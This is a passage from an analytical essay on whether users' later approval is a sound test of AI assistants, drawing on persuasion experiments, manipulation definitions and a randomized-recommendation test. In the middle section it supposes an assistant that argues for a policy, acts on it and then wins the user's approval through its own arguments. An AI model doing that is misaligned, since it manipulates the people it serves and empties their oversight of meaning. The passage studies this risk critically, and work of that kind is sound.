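These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, and nobody has measured how strongly assistants influence their users. But the model is useful because it shows a problem that a user's approval would not reveal. Tomašev and colleagues assume that people trust an assistant more when it agrees with them, so a user can stay satisfied with her assistant while both drift out of touch with her circumstances.

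### Approval that an assistant can produce

A user's later approval is a weak test if an assistant can bring it about. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far on how much AI can change people's minds in a short conversation. In its first experiment, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human who argued for the policy, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

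The AI shifted people 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did, 5.6 points further than people who had come through a persuasion tournament, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters. The debaters had helped choose the topics, had prepared for about eight hours and could earn cash bonuses. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 percent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to the human groups. In a separate experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

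An assistant could argue for one of these policies, act on it and then ask the user whether she approved. Nearly half of the initial opponents would support the policy after fifteen minutes, so an assistant that relied on reflective endorsement could produce much of the approval through its own arguments.

We should be careful about calling this manipulation. The AI was told to persuade by giving information, and its advantage seems to come from how much it could provide. It wrote 294 words per reply, against 54 for the debaters, and answered almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Some of the people who changed their minds may have learned something new. Thaler and Sunstein's standard is what people would choose with complete information, so some of these changes could count as improvements.

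But an AI that argues for one side chooses which facts to provide. The AI in the experiment argued only for the policy, so the results do not show how many people would have moved the other way if it had argued against it. That number matters most here, because people whom the AI could lead to either conclusion resemble Thomas, whose decision about his operation depended on what his doctor stressed.

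It also matters how long such changes last. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which short conversations with an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Lasting approval is some evidence that a person did not merely give in to momentary pressure, but a false belief can last just as long. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports conflicting results on whether knowing the user well makes an assistant more persuasive. In one study, messages tailored to people's personalities worked much better, while in another, personalisation added little.

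Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an AI manipulates someone when it steers her into situations where her behaviour serves her own goals badly. This definition could help in principle, but applying it requires knowing her goals, and their main result is that we cannot infer those from her behaviour alone.

A company could instead test its assistant by varying the advice. Suppose the assistant recommends Gold to a randomly chosen half of new employees and Bronze to the rest. A year later, 80 percent of each half prefer the plan the assistant recommended. Judged by later approval, both recommendations did well. But Goldin and Reck's reasoning about pension defaults applies here. In each half, only 20 percent preferred the plan that the assistant had not recommended. If nobody reacts against the advice, this means that 40 percent of employees have a preference that does not depend on the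 assistant, divided equally between the plans. The other 60 percent would have preferred whichever plan it recommended. The test would not identify them individually, so the assistant could not tell from Mary's approval whether she was one of them.
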